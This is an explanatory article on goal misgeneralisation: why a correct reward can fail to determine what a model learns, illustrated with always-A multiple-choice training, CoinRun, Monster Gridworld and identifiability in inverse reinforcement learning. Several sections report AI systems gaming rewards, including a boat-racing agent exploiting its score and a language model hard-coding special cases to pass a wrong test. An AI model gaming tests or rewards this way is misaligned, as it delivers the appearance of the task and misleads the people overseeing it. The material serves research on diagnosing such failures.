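# When a correct reward does not settle what a model learns, and how randomised tests tell solving from exploiting

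## Background: training on questions whose answer is always A

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a grader scores it with a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of language models use this method for mathematics and programming, among other things, because a simple program can check answers in those fields against known solutions. Even when the grader is always right, training can produce a model that does something other than the task. This happens when two ways of answering earn the same reward on every training question, so the rewards do not favour either one.

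### One question, two ways of answering

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints a problem for schoolchildren from a larger collection. Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. How many does she sell altogether?

- A. 72
- B. 24
- C. 96
- D. 144

The original problem has no answer options. The three wrong options here match mistakes a pupil might make: 24 is the figure for May alone, 96 counts April twice, and 144 comes from doubling instead of halving.

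A model that does the arithmetic gets 24 for May, adds 48 to get 72 and chooses A, as does a model that answers A to every question. The answer key correctly lists A, so the grader correctly gives both models a reward of 1.

On a single question that is luck, but suppose someone builds a whole training set in which the right option is always A. The clips problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Three more GSM8K problems, again with the right answer at A, give the following rewards.

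| Training question | Right answer, at option A | Model that solves the problem | Model that always answers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips sold in April and May | 72 | chooses A, reward 1 | chooses A, reward 1 |
| Cookies for each of 16 people who share eight dozen | 6 | chooses A, reward 1 | chooses A, reward 1 |
| Dollars earned from 176 gallons of milk at $3.50 each | 616 | chooses A, reward 1 | chooses A, reward 1 |
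| Sodas left when guests drink 25 out of 36 | 11 | chooses A, reward 1 | chooses A, reward 1 |

The last two columns would stay identical if the table included all of the roughly 7,500 problems in GSM8K's training set. The answer key has no mistakes, and the model that always answers A is not exploiting a flaw in the grader, because each of its answers is correct.

The two models differ only on questions outside the training set. If the texts of options A and C in the clips question are swapped, so that 72 is at C, the solving model chooses C, while the model that always answers A still chooses A, which is now 96. Always-A training never includes such a question. Shuffled training uses the same problems but spreads the right option over all four letters, so a model that always answered A would miss the reward about three times in four.

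The example is crude, and people who build training data often take precautions against position effects. For instance, in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) had a language model compare pairs of responses and assigned the labels A and B at random to reduce positional bias. The crude case is useful because the questions, the options and the key are all sound, so the only flaw is the placement of the right answer.

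### Policy, reward and training distribution

A policy is the rule a model uses to turn an input into an output. Language models sample their text, so the rule assigns a probability to each possible output. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the policy as π(y | x), the probability of response y given prompt x. "Work out the answer and choose the matching option" and "choose A" are both policies.

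The reward is a number r(x, y) that depends on the prompt x and the response y. For a multiple-choice question, the simplest version is 1 if the chosen letter matches the answer key and 0 otherwise.

The training distribution describes which inputs appear in training and how often. Its support is the set of inputs that can appear at all. In the example, the support includes the clips question with 72 at option A but not the same question with 72 at option C.

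Training tries to make one quantity as large as possible, the average reward over the training distribution:

J(π) = average of r(x, y), with x drawn from the training distribution and y from π(y | x).

In general reinforcement learning, an agent passes through a sequence of states and collects rewards along the way. Liu and colleagues explain that much work on language models uses a simpler version, in which each prompt stands alone and the response earns a single reward. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same objective with graders that give 1 or 0. With such a grader, the objective J(π) is the share of training questions that the policy π gets right, averaged over many samples. On the always-A set, a perfect solver and the policy "choose A" both reach the maximum, J = 1. Questions outside the support of the training distribution have no weight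 in the average, so a policy's answers to them do not affect J.

The correct answer is always A in this training set, so position is a confound, meaning a surface feature that accompanies the right answer in every training example. A policy earns the same reward whether it always picks A or works out the answer. A policy that earns its reward by following the confound instead of doing the task is called a shortcut. Data can contain a confound without containing any errors.

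Developers usually test a trained model on held-out questions, which it did not see in training. The standard way to get them is to split a collection at random. Cobbe and colleagues held out about 1,000 GSM8K problems, and they asked for problems that differed in more than superficial detail, because a model can pass a test full of near-copies without having learned much. A random split guards against memorised answers, but if the right option is A throughout the collection, it is also A throughout the held-out set, and a model that always chooses A gets full marks on questions it has never seen.

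### Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker

Reinforcement learning for language models first became known in a different form, in which people compare pairs of responses and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. A reward model can be wrong because its predictions are only estimates. For tasks with a definite answer, *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced it with a program that gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and nothing otherwise, and named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-AI used the same idea in *DeepSeek-R1*, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. It avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit them in long training runs.

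Neither of the rewards in *DeepSeek-R1* depends on the quality of the written reasoning. This was deliberate, to leave the model free to find its own methods, but it has a known drawback. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions by their final answers alone, and noted that some reached the correct number through flawed reasoning and were still counted as correct.

*DeepSeek-R1* and the always-A experiment of 2026 both use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each question, the algorithm samples a group of answers from the current model, 64 in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1*, and the grader scores each one. To calculate an answer's advantage, the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards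 spread. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model gives four answers to the clips question and only one is A. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the A answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. To keep changes gradual, GRPO limits how much a single update can gain and penalises moving far from a reference model. It uses the group average as the expected reward, whereas an older method, proximal policy optimisation, typically needs a second model of similar size to estimate it.

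The advantage calculation uses only rewards, so two answers in the same group that both choose A get the same advantage, even if one includes correct arithmetic and the other includes none.

A reliable checker does not settle what a model learns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the advantage of checkers is that they avoid reward-model error. It names one remaining way to fail, which is for solutions to pass the check without being genuinely correct, as when code exploits weak tests. The rule "choose A" does not fail in this way, because its answer to the clips question passes the check and is correct. One could fairly object that a right letter with no arithmetic behind it is not a genuine solution. But as long as the checker grades only letters, making it more accurate cannot help, because its verdicts on the letters are already right.

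That leaves open why a reward that is always correct can fail to determine which policy a model learns, and what kind of test, run after training, shows which policy it learned.

### Where the problem comes from

Both questions are older than reinforcement learning on language models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) brought together failures that various fields had known under names such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect. In one example, rats seemed to tell apart the colours of a maze's walls despite their poor colour vision, but they were using the smell of the paint.

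Geirhos and colleagues give a toy example for neural networks that closely resembles the always-A set. A network has to sort pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. Shape and location both sort these pictures perfectly, and nothing in the training data marks shape as the intended rule. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as rules that do well on new examples from the training distribution but fail on examples that differ from it systematically, such as pictures with the stars and moons in other places.

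In their example, a network learns from labelled pictures. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in agents that learn from reward. One of these agents played the video game CoinRun, and during its training the coin was always at the far end of the level. They were concerned that an agent might keep its skills in a new situation but use them for something its designers did not intend. They first called this an objective robustness failure and later adopted the term goal misgeneralisation from Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*.

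Shah and colleagues extended the idea to any learning system and stressed that it can occur even when all the training feedback is correct. They use "goal" to describe behaviour, so a model need not represent a goal internally or want anything. One of their examples involved the language model Gopher, which had to evaluate expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking a user for the unknown values. Its prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns.

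Later papers introduced more precise terms. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses "distinguishing" for levels in which the true goal and its proxy call for different behaviour. The clips question with 72 at C is the equivalent here. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines goal-environment ambiguity, in which two objectives have the same set of optimal policies in every situation that training covers. "Choose the correct option" and "choose option A" are two such objectives on the always-A set.

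In 2026 several groups ran controlled experiments on language models trained with reinforcement learning. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, prepared a model to answer as one of two characters, Alice or Bob, each of whom correctly answers questions with one label and refuses questions with the other. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions with a single label and tested the model on both. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, worked with models that can search the web or run code. They added an irrelevant cue, such as the tag "[REFERENCE]", to factual questions that benefit from a search, trained with GRPO, and then added the same cue to maths problems, where searching does not help. Their task reward was based on the final answer, so an unnecessary search did not lower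 it if the answer was correct.

The clips example follows the design of Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar's *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned GSM8K problems into four-option questions and trained models with the right option always at A. They then tested the models on unseen questions with the right option in random positions.

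## How a reward can be right every time and still not settle the policy

Mishra and colleagues describe the reward in their always-A experiment as correct for each example but underspecified at the policy level. People who call a reward correct may be making any of three claims, and separating them helps explain how both descriptions can be true.

- The reward is right on every training example. Each time the grader scores an answer in training, the answer gets the score it deserves.
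- The reward rule is right on every possible input. The same grader would also score answers properly on questions that training never includes.
- The reward and the training distribution together pick out one policy. Only one way of answering earns the highest average reward, so any procedure that reaches the maximum has found that policy.

A reward rule can be correct on every possible input, and therefore on every training example, and still give more than one policy the highest reward. The grader for the clips question scores answers correctly whether 72 is option A or option C. But if the correct answer is always A in training, a model that solves the problem and a model that always answers A earn the same reward.

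Such a tie is called underidentification. A reward r and a training distribution D underidentify the policy if at least two policies reach the maximum of J, the average reward in training, and behave differently on some input outside the support of D. This depends on both the reward and the distribution, so the same reward can underidentify the policy with one training distribution but not with another.

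### Why the reward cannot rank the tied policies

If D(x) is the probability of input x in training, the average reward written out in full is

J(π) = Σₓ D(x) · Σᵧ π(y | x) · r(x, y).

D(x) is 0 for an input outside the support, so the average depends only on what a policy does with inputs that occur in training.

If the grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, any two policies that are right on all of those inputs have J = 1. Nothing so far restricts their answers to other questions, so one policy could get all of these right and the other could get them all wrong. The reward still cannot rank one above the other.

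None of these steps relies on a grading error. They also hold when GRPO uses sampled answers instead of computing J exactly, because the samples come from training questions, and two policies that answer A to all of them receive the same rewards.

The argument covers only which policies can be distinguished by their rewards. Training may still be more likely to produce some of the tied policies than others, because the starting model and the training algorithm have their own biases.

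### A count with eight inputs

A small example shows how many policies can tie. The clips problem, with right answer 72, and the sodas problem, with right answer 11, each have four versions, one with the right option at each of A, B, C and D, for a total of eight inputs. A deterministic policy always gives the same letter for the same input, so it can be written as a list of eight letters, and there are 4⁸ = 65,536 such lists.

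Always-A training includes two of the eight inputs. To earn the full reward, a policy must answer A to both, but it can give any of the four letters for each of the other six. So 4⁶ = 4,096 policies have a perfect training score, and they perform very differently on the six inputs left out of training.

| Right answers on the six other inputs | Number of policies with a perfect training score |
|---|---|
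| 0 | 729 |
| 1 | 1,458 |
| 2 | 1,215 |
| 3 | 540 |
| 4 | 135 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 1 |

Only one of the 4,096 tied policies is right on all eight inputs. "Choose A" is among the 729 that get none of the other six right. Most of the others are arbitrary lists of letters that no one would expect a model to learn, so the chance that training produces a solver is not 1 in 4,096. If policies may also choose letters at random, with any probabilities, the number of tied policies is infinite.

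Adding the clips question with 72 at C to the training set cuts the 4,096 policies to 1,024 and rules out "choose A". Each further input divides the number by four, so a single policy remains only after training on all eight.

With the same eight inputs, some of the three claims can be true while others are false. We can see this by comparing the proper grader, which rewards the letter in the answer key, with a bad one that rewards the letter A.

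| Grader pays for | Training inputs | Right on every training example | Right on every possible input | Policies with the highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the letter in the key | the two always-A inputs | yes | yes | 4,096 |
| the letter A | the two always-A inputs | yes | no | 4,096 |
| the letter in the key | all eight | yes | yes | 1, the solver |
| the letter A | all eight | no | no | 1, "choose A" |

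On the two always-A inputs, both graders agree on the score of every answer, so nobody can tell from the scores which grader the developers used. The last row shows that a wrong reward can also pick out a single policy, so a unique winner is not evidence that the reward is correct.

### Two parameter settings with the same score

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and these affect its answers to all inputs. Training on questions where the right option is at A can therefore change how the network answers when the right option is at C. Shah and colleagues set out a general model of misgeneralisation that allows for this.

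In their model, the developers want a function f\* that maps inputs to outputs. The learning system can implement a family of functions f_θ, one for each setting θ of its parameters. A scoring function s(f_θ, D_train) measures how well each function does on the training data. Misgeneralisation can occur when two settings, θ₁ and θ₂, both do well on the training data but behave differently on the test data. In the clips example, θ₁ makes the network solve the problem, θ₂ makes it choose A, and the test data include the version with 72 at C.

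Unlike the count, this model leaves out policies that the network cannot implement. That may remove many of the arbitrary lists, but the tie remains as long as the network can implement both solving and choosing A. According to Shah and colleagues, which setting results depends on "the inductive biases of the model and random effects", such as the parameters' starting values. They acknowledge that their account does not predict the outcome.

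The two settings do not have to score exactly the same in training, as long as both do well. In one of their experiments, an agent in a simple grid game gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. Once the monsters were gone, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It had the information to avoid this, since in training it had earned points for apples and never for shields, but a policy that favoured shields did well enough in short episodes. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, some of which had stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

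### The formal version of 2026

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* states this possibility as a lemma about goals. A goal here is a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. The paper calls the training objective U and a rival goal Ũ. In the clips example, U gives 1 for the letter in the key and Ũ gives 1 for the letter A.

In its Definition 7, goal-environment ambiguity means that two goals, U and Ũ, have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution in S, the set of training distributions. Always-A training has one such distribution, and under it the optimal policies for each goal are exactly those that always answer A.

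Ambiguity does no harm if the two goals also agree everywhere else. The paper therefore defines Ũ as substantially diverging from U if there is some distribution under which every policy that maximises Ũ is very suboptimal for U (Definition 8). It sets no numerical threshold for "very". If the right option is equally often at A, B, C and D, a policy that maximises Ũ always answers A and scores 0.25 on U, while a solver scores 1. If the right option is never at A, the policy that always answers A scores 0.

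Lemma 1 combines the two definitions. It applies to a training strategy that may output any agent optimal for U on the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the strategy may output an agent that, on new distributions, pursues Ũ and performs very badly under U.

The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Consider an agent that is optimal for Ũ under every distribution, in training and outside it. "Choose A" is such an agent.
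2. On the training distributions, U and Ũ have the same optimal policies, so this agent is optimal for U there as well.
3. By assumption, the training strategy may output any agent that is optimal for U in training, so it may output this one.
4. Because Ũ substantially diverges from U, there is a new distribution on which the agent does very badly by U.

The proof is short because it relies mostly on the assumption in step 3, which the paper calls indifference between capable agents. A training strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. The two agents need not be equally likely. Developers with good evidence that their method favours solving over choosing A could reject the assumption for that pair, and the lemma would no longer apply to it, but they would have to find that evidence somewhere other than in the training rewards. The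 paper then applies the result to fallible evaluators who happen to make no mistakes during training.

### Whether more data would help

Adding more training questions does not settle the policy if the right option is always at A. Suppose a third problem, again in four versions, joins the clips and the sodas. There are now twelve inputs and 4¹² = 16,777,216 deterministic policies, of which 4⁹ = 262,144 are perfect on the three always-A inputs. More policies tie than before, because the new problem also brings three versions that training leaves out. The 4,096 ways of answering the original eight inputs that were perfect in training are all still possible. Mishra and colleagues trained on 1,266 questions. In four placements each, these make 5,064 inputs, and always-A training leaves the answers to 3,798 of them open.

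Varied training levels do not settle which goal an agent learns if the rewarded goal always coincides with another one. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on program-generated levels with different layouts and obstacles, which taught them to get through unfamiliar levels. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so the reward did not favour going for the coin over going to the end. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more reliably.

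How many such examples training needs depends partly on how close it gets to the highest average reward. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that training finds some policy within ε of that maximum, and that a share α of the training levels distinguish the true goal from the proxy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proves that if α is no larger than ε, at least one of the policies that training might find follows the proxy perfectly and does badly wherever distinguishing levels are common.

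In the multiple-choice case, suppose the right option is A in 995 of 1,000 training questions and B, C or D in the other five. The policy "Choose A" then scores 0.995. A training procedure that may stop anywhere within 0.01 of the maximum could stop there, although the policy would score 0.25 on a position-randomised test. The theorem assumes a reliable reward on the distinguishing levels, so grading errors do not cause this failure. Like Lemma 1, the theorem proves that the failure is possible but does not estimate how often it happens. It is therefore compatible with the CoinRun result, where a small share of distinguishing levels made a large difference.

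### Whether the reward was really correct

This kind of reward scores answers one at a time, so it can be correct without penalising the shortcut. To penalise the shortcut, it would have to mark down a correct A, which would make the score wrong. A model that solved the problem and answered A would lose the same points.

It is clearer to locate the fault in the combination of grader and questions than to call a reward correct only if it leads to the intended policy. Under that definition, the same grader, with the same code, would be correct in shuffled training and incorrect in always-A training. Shah and colleagues similarly describe the feedback in goal misgeneralisation as underspecified rather than incorrect.

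The objection is stronger if it means that the reward covered too little. Mishra and colleagues gave one reward for the right format and one for the right option, but none for sound reasoning, a correct number in the working, or agreement between the working and the chosen option. A grader that also checked the working would rule out a model that writes no arithmetic and answers A, but not one that works out 72 correctly and then chooses A regardless of where 72 is. In always-A training, that second model can write the same text as a model that looks for 72 among the options, so any grader of the text must give both the same score.

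### Whether this is ordinary generalisation

A sceptic might reply that machine learning has always had this problem, because no finite set of examples determines a function on inputs it does not contain. Strictly speaking, shuffled training does not settle the policy either, since it leaves open what a model does with questions it has never seen.

Goal misgeneralisation is a kind of generalisation failure, and Shah and colleagues class it as one. But in the more familiar kind, the training sample is too small, so the model fits accidents of its examples and does worse on new ones from the same distribution. A held-out set reveals the gap, and more data from that distribution tends to close it. When the correct answer is always A, a model that solves the questions and a model that always answers A score the same on a held-out set from that distribution, and even an unlimited supply of such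 questions wouldn't change that.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe this condition for systems that learn from labelled data. They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many predictors that perform similarly on held-out data from the training distribution. Across applications in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records, they trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training. The models did equally well on ordinary held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which use inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour. This variation showed that the training task had not determined the models' behaviour, whereas a uniform drop on the stress tests could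 have meant that the test inputs were harder.

D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from a conflict between doing well in training and doing the task as intended. In a case they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have reflected information that was not otherwise in the image. If so, a network that looked only at the skin would have scored worse in training than one that also used the marks. Always-A training involves no such conflict, because the solver already gets full marks. Instead, the training data lacks examples in which the right option is somewhere other than A. D'Amour and colleagues compare this kind of gap to a lack of positivity, which in causal inference means that some relevant combination never occurs in the data.

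The sceptic's point does show that underidentification alone is a weak criticism, since it applies to almost any training set. A tie deserves attention when training could plausibly produce the unwanted policy, the inputs that separate it from the intended one will come up, and the unwanted policy does much worse on those inputs. Shuffled training leaves many ties, but none of them includes "choose A", which earns only about a quarter of the reward.

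### The reverse problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour of an agent, such as a human driver, and tries to infer the reward that the agent is maximising. Langosco and colleagues point out that it was already well known that behaviour may not be enough to identify the reward. Their experiments showed a similar problem in the opposite direction, when reinforcement learning starts from a reward and produces behaviour.

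Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give several reasons why observed behaviour can fail to identify a reward. A reward that is the same everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, so it fits any observed behaviour. Rescaling a reward or adding a constant to it changes no decision. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call these cases representational and regard the differences between scales as superficial, like a choice between dollars and cents. The remaining cause, which they call experimental unidentifiability, is that the observed behaviour may be optimal under two rewards that really differ.

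Many rewards can be consistent with an agent's behaviour even when an observer knows its entire policy in one fixed environment. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows this for agents whose objective favours some randomness in their choices as well as reward. The observer can pick any value function, which gives the expected future reward from each state, and construct a reward that fits both that function and the policy.

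In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer sees the behaviour and tries to infer the unknown reward. In always-A training, the developers wrote the reward and know it exactly, but they do not know how the resulting model will behave on other inputs. Methods for recovering a hidden reward therefore cannot remove the tie.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several rewards can fit even unlimited data equally well. They add that this ambiguity is harmless if all of those rewards lead to the same result in the intended application. By that standard, the ambiguity between "choose the correct option" and "choose option A" would be harmless only if the correct option were A in every question the model was given.

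Amin and Singh proposed observing the agent in more than one environment, as a psychologist might watch a mouse in several mazes. If the observer can choose how actions lead from one state to another, a few well-chosen environments remove the experimental kind of ambiguity. Someone who wants to know what a model learned from always-A training faces a similar problem. The model's answers to always-A questions fit both goals, however many one collects, but the two goals lead to different answers when the right option is C.

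## Telling this failure from flawed rewards and from lost ability

A model that does badly on new inputs may have learned a shortcut. It may also have learned from a flawed reward, or be unable to do the task under the new conditions. Two questions about the training help to sort such cases:

- Did the reward give any output the wrong score?
- Did the training data include inputs on which the intended policy and the unwanted policy behave differently?

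The answer to both questions is no for always-A training. Researchers have documented other combinations of answers, including a case in which a model began to cheat more often even though every training answer was honest.

### Flawed rewards

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players. Circling earned more reward in training than racing did, so the failure came from a flawed reward rather than a tie between the two behaviours.

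Langosco and colleagues point out that unwanted behaviour caused by a misspecified reward still scores highly on that reward, whereas a model with goal misgeneralisation scores poorly on the reward it was trained with once conditions change. For the clips question with 72 at C, the answer key scores "choose A" as 0, but a bad grader that rewards the letter A would score it as 1. Diagnosing a failure this way requires questions from outside the training set, where the two graders disagree.

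Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they build into the reward, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes the system's behaviour. In the boat race, the design objective differs from the ideal one, a problem many researchers call outer misalignment. When a model learns to choose A from a correct answer key, the revealed objective differs from the design objective, which they call inner misalignment.

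Sometimes nobody can tell whether the reward was right. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspected that its training had included few harmful questions, so giving an informative answer had nearly always been right. But the labellers who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first, and if they preferred answers like this one, the reward was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the rewards for such questions were noisy because the labellers disagreed. Shah and colleagues left the case open.

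### CoinRun

In CoinRun, the reward was right, but the training levels did not separate the two goals. The agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Nothing else earns a reward. The coin was always next to the right-hand wall in the 100,000 training levels, but Langosco and colleagues put it in random reachable places in the test levels.

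The agents kept their skill at getting through levels, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end. *CoinRun videos*, a set of recordings from a replication by Shah and colleagues, shows the same behaviour. The agent dodges monsters and obstacles, reaches the end without the coin, and scores nothing when time runs out.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, so the share of coins collected is hard to interpret without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin at the end collected the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. An untrained baseline that chose at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's score is weak evidence of partial success.

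Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and their agents missed the real coin less often than that. In the replication by Shah and colleagues, the agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The results therefore differ on whether the coin attracted the agents at all, but the agents did not reliably go for it in either study.

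"Go right" and "go to the wall" describe the agents' behaviour in the training levels equally well. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases and continued through it every time, which supports "go right". The critic, the second network that proximal policy optimisation uses to estimate expected reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on those values. So the network that chose the agent's actions and the critic learned different proxies for the coin from the same training.

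Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in some of the training levels. They counted an agent that died or got stuck as a failure of capability, and one that missed the coin but reached the end as misgeneralising. Randomising the coin in 2% of levels, about 2,000, substantially reduced misgeneralisation, and randomising more levels reduced it further. Not all of those 2,000 levels distinguished getting the coin from reaching the end, because a randomly placed coin sometimes lies on the path of an agent that just goes right.

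The extra training levels did not have to cover every coin position in the test. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent went for coins anywhere in a level.

### When the distinguishing inputs are rare

In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues' game with apples, shields and monsters, some of the training experience did separate the two goals. The game starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters on a 14 by 14 grid. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone. Agents trained on 25-step episodes rarely reached the stage without monsters.

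For each episode length, Shah and colleagues trained ten agents, dropped the best and the worst, and ran the other eight through 100 episodes of 200 steps. The agents trained on 25-step episodes favoured shields but did not ignore apples altogether. Those trained on 100-step episodes collected shields at roughly the rate of a random agent once they had destroyed the monsters, which suggests that they no longer sought shields.

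Strict underidentification requires a tie for the highest average reward, and there was no tie here, because an agent that keeps collecting shields after the monsters are gone misses some apples and so earns less reward. This is better called weak identification, because the intended policy earns more reward in training, but the difference is so small that training may still produce another policy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent that always prefers shields misses one apple in every 20 short episodes. It loses an average of 0.05 points per episode, while a single collision with a monster loses it a whole point. Training can greatly increase the agent's reward by teaching it to avoid monsters and still leave that small loss in place.

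The amount of distinguishing data needed varies from task to task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues always put a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged that region in steps. Performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

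How training uses the data also matters. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compared ordinary training, which draws levels at random, with methods that look for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. In most settings, these methods picked distinguishing levels more often than chance would. In a similar cheese game where 1% of the available levels were distinguishing, all of these methods led to the intended goal, while ordinary training still failed.

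Developers can correct weak identification by showing the model the rare distinguishing inputs more often. Reweighting would not help with a strict tie like the always-A questions, because the two policies earn the same reward on all of them. Developers would have to add new questions or move the options in the old ones.

### A wrong goal or a lost ability

We can tell a wrong goal from a lost ability only by looking at what the system does under the new conditions, not by asking either question about its training. Shah and colleagues show this with a single agent that failed in both ways.

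The agent moved through a three-dimensional world with obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for visiting the correct next sphere and lost reward for visiting a wrong one. Training sometimes included a partner that knew the order, and the agent learned to follow it and to remember the order after it left. Learning from another actor's behaviour in this way is called cultural transmission. The reward depended only on the agent's own visits, so following the partner was not itself rewarded.

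At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere. The agent followed it around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It could have noticed the problem, since its observations included its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

In a separate test, the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down. The agent got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. The reward was correct in both tests, and neither anti-experts nor flipped views had occurred in training. But only the agent that followed the anti-expert could still find its way around, so only that agent showed goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues draw a similar distinction for CoinRun, where changing the picture's contrast caused a capability failure.

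An agent that loses its ability usually does less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong goal. In the spheres game, an agent that stands still or wanders at random typically scores 0 or 1, while one that competently follows the anti-expert scores well below zero.

Langosco and colleagues also tried to measure the distinction. They compare how likely a recorded path would be under two explanations: that it came from an agent heading for some goal, or that it came from a "device", a fixed rule that picks each move from the agent's immediate surroundings. A policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward and the goal-directed explanation fits its path better. They tested this on artificial paths in a 20 by 20 grid. Paths to the goal's former position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as paths to its actual position. The probability was about 0.07 for paths that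 wandered at random from an unfamiliar start until they met a memorised route.

The method worked on the grid because the researchers could list every possible goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that choosing sensible starting probabilities for goals in general is hard, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

### Honest training answers and more cheating

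Correct scores and distinguishing inputs together do not guarantee the intended behaviour either. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave the language model GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. In one problem, the function had to return the smallest of three numbers, but a test case expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct function returns 0 and fails that test, while a "hack" passes it by treating those numbers as a special case.

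The experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers told the model to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this instruction, 28% of its answers were hacks.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem, used a language model to judge which were hacks, and kept only honest ones. They also checked the resulting set by hand.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest answers but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking. For comparison, they trained another copy with the instruction left in.
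4. They tested both copies on new problems from the same source, with and without the instruction.

The copy trained without the instruction hacked significantly more often than the original model, while the copy trained with it hacked less often. Every problem contained a wrong test case, so honest code and hacked code always differed, and every training answer was honest. Azarbal and colleagues note that the training set was therefore not underspecified relative to the test set, whereas in goal misgeneralisation it is.

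The proposed explanation is that training also reinforced the reasoning before each answer. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% identified an incorrect test. In the smallest-number problem, the model discussed working around the incorrect test, then said it would write the correct function first. This kind of training makes the whole text more likely, including the reasoning, so the model may have learned to produce reasoning about hacking when nobody had suggested it.

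Another possible explanation was subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text written by a copy of itself, even when the text does not openly show it. To test this, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with. But in every model, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it, so subliminal learning cannot explain the whole effect.

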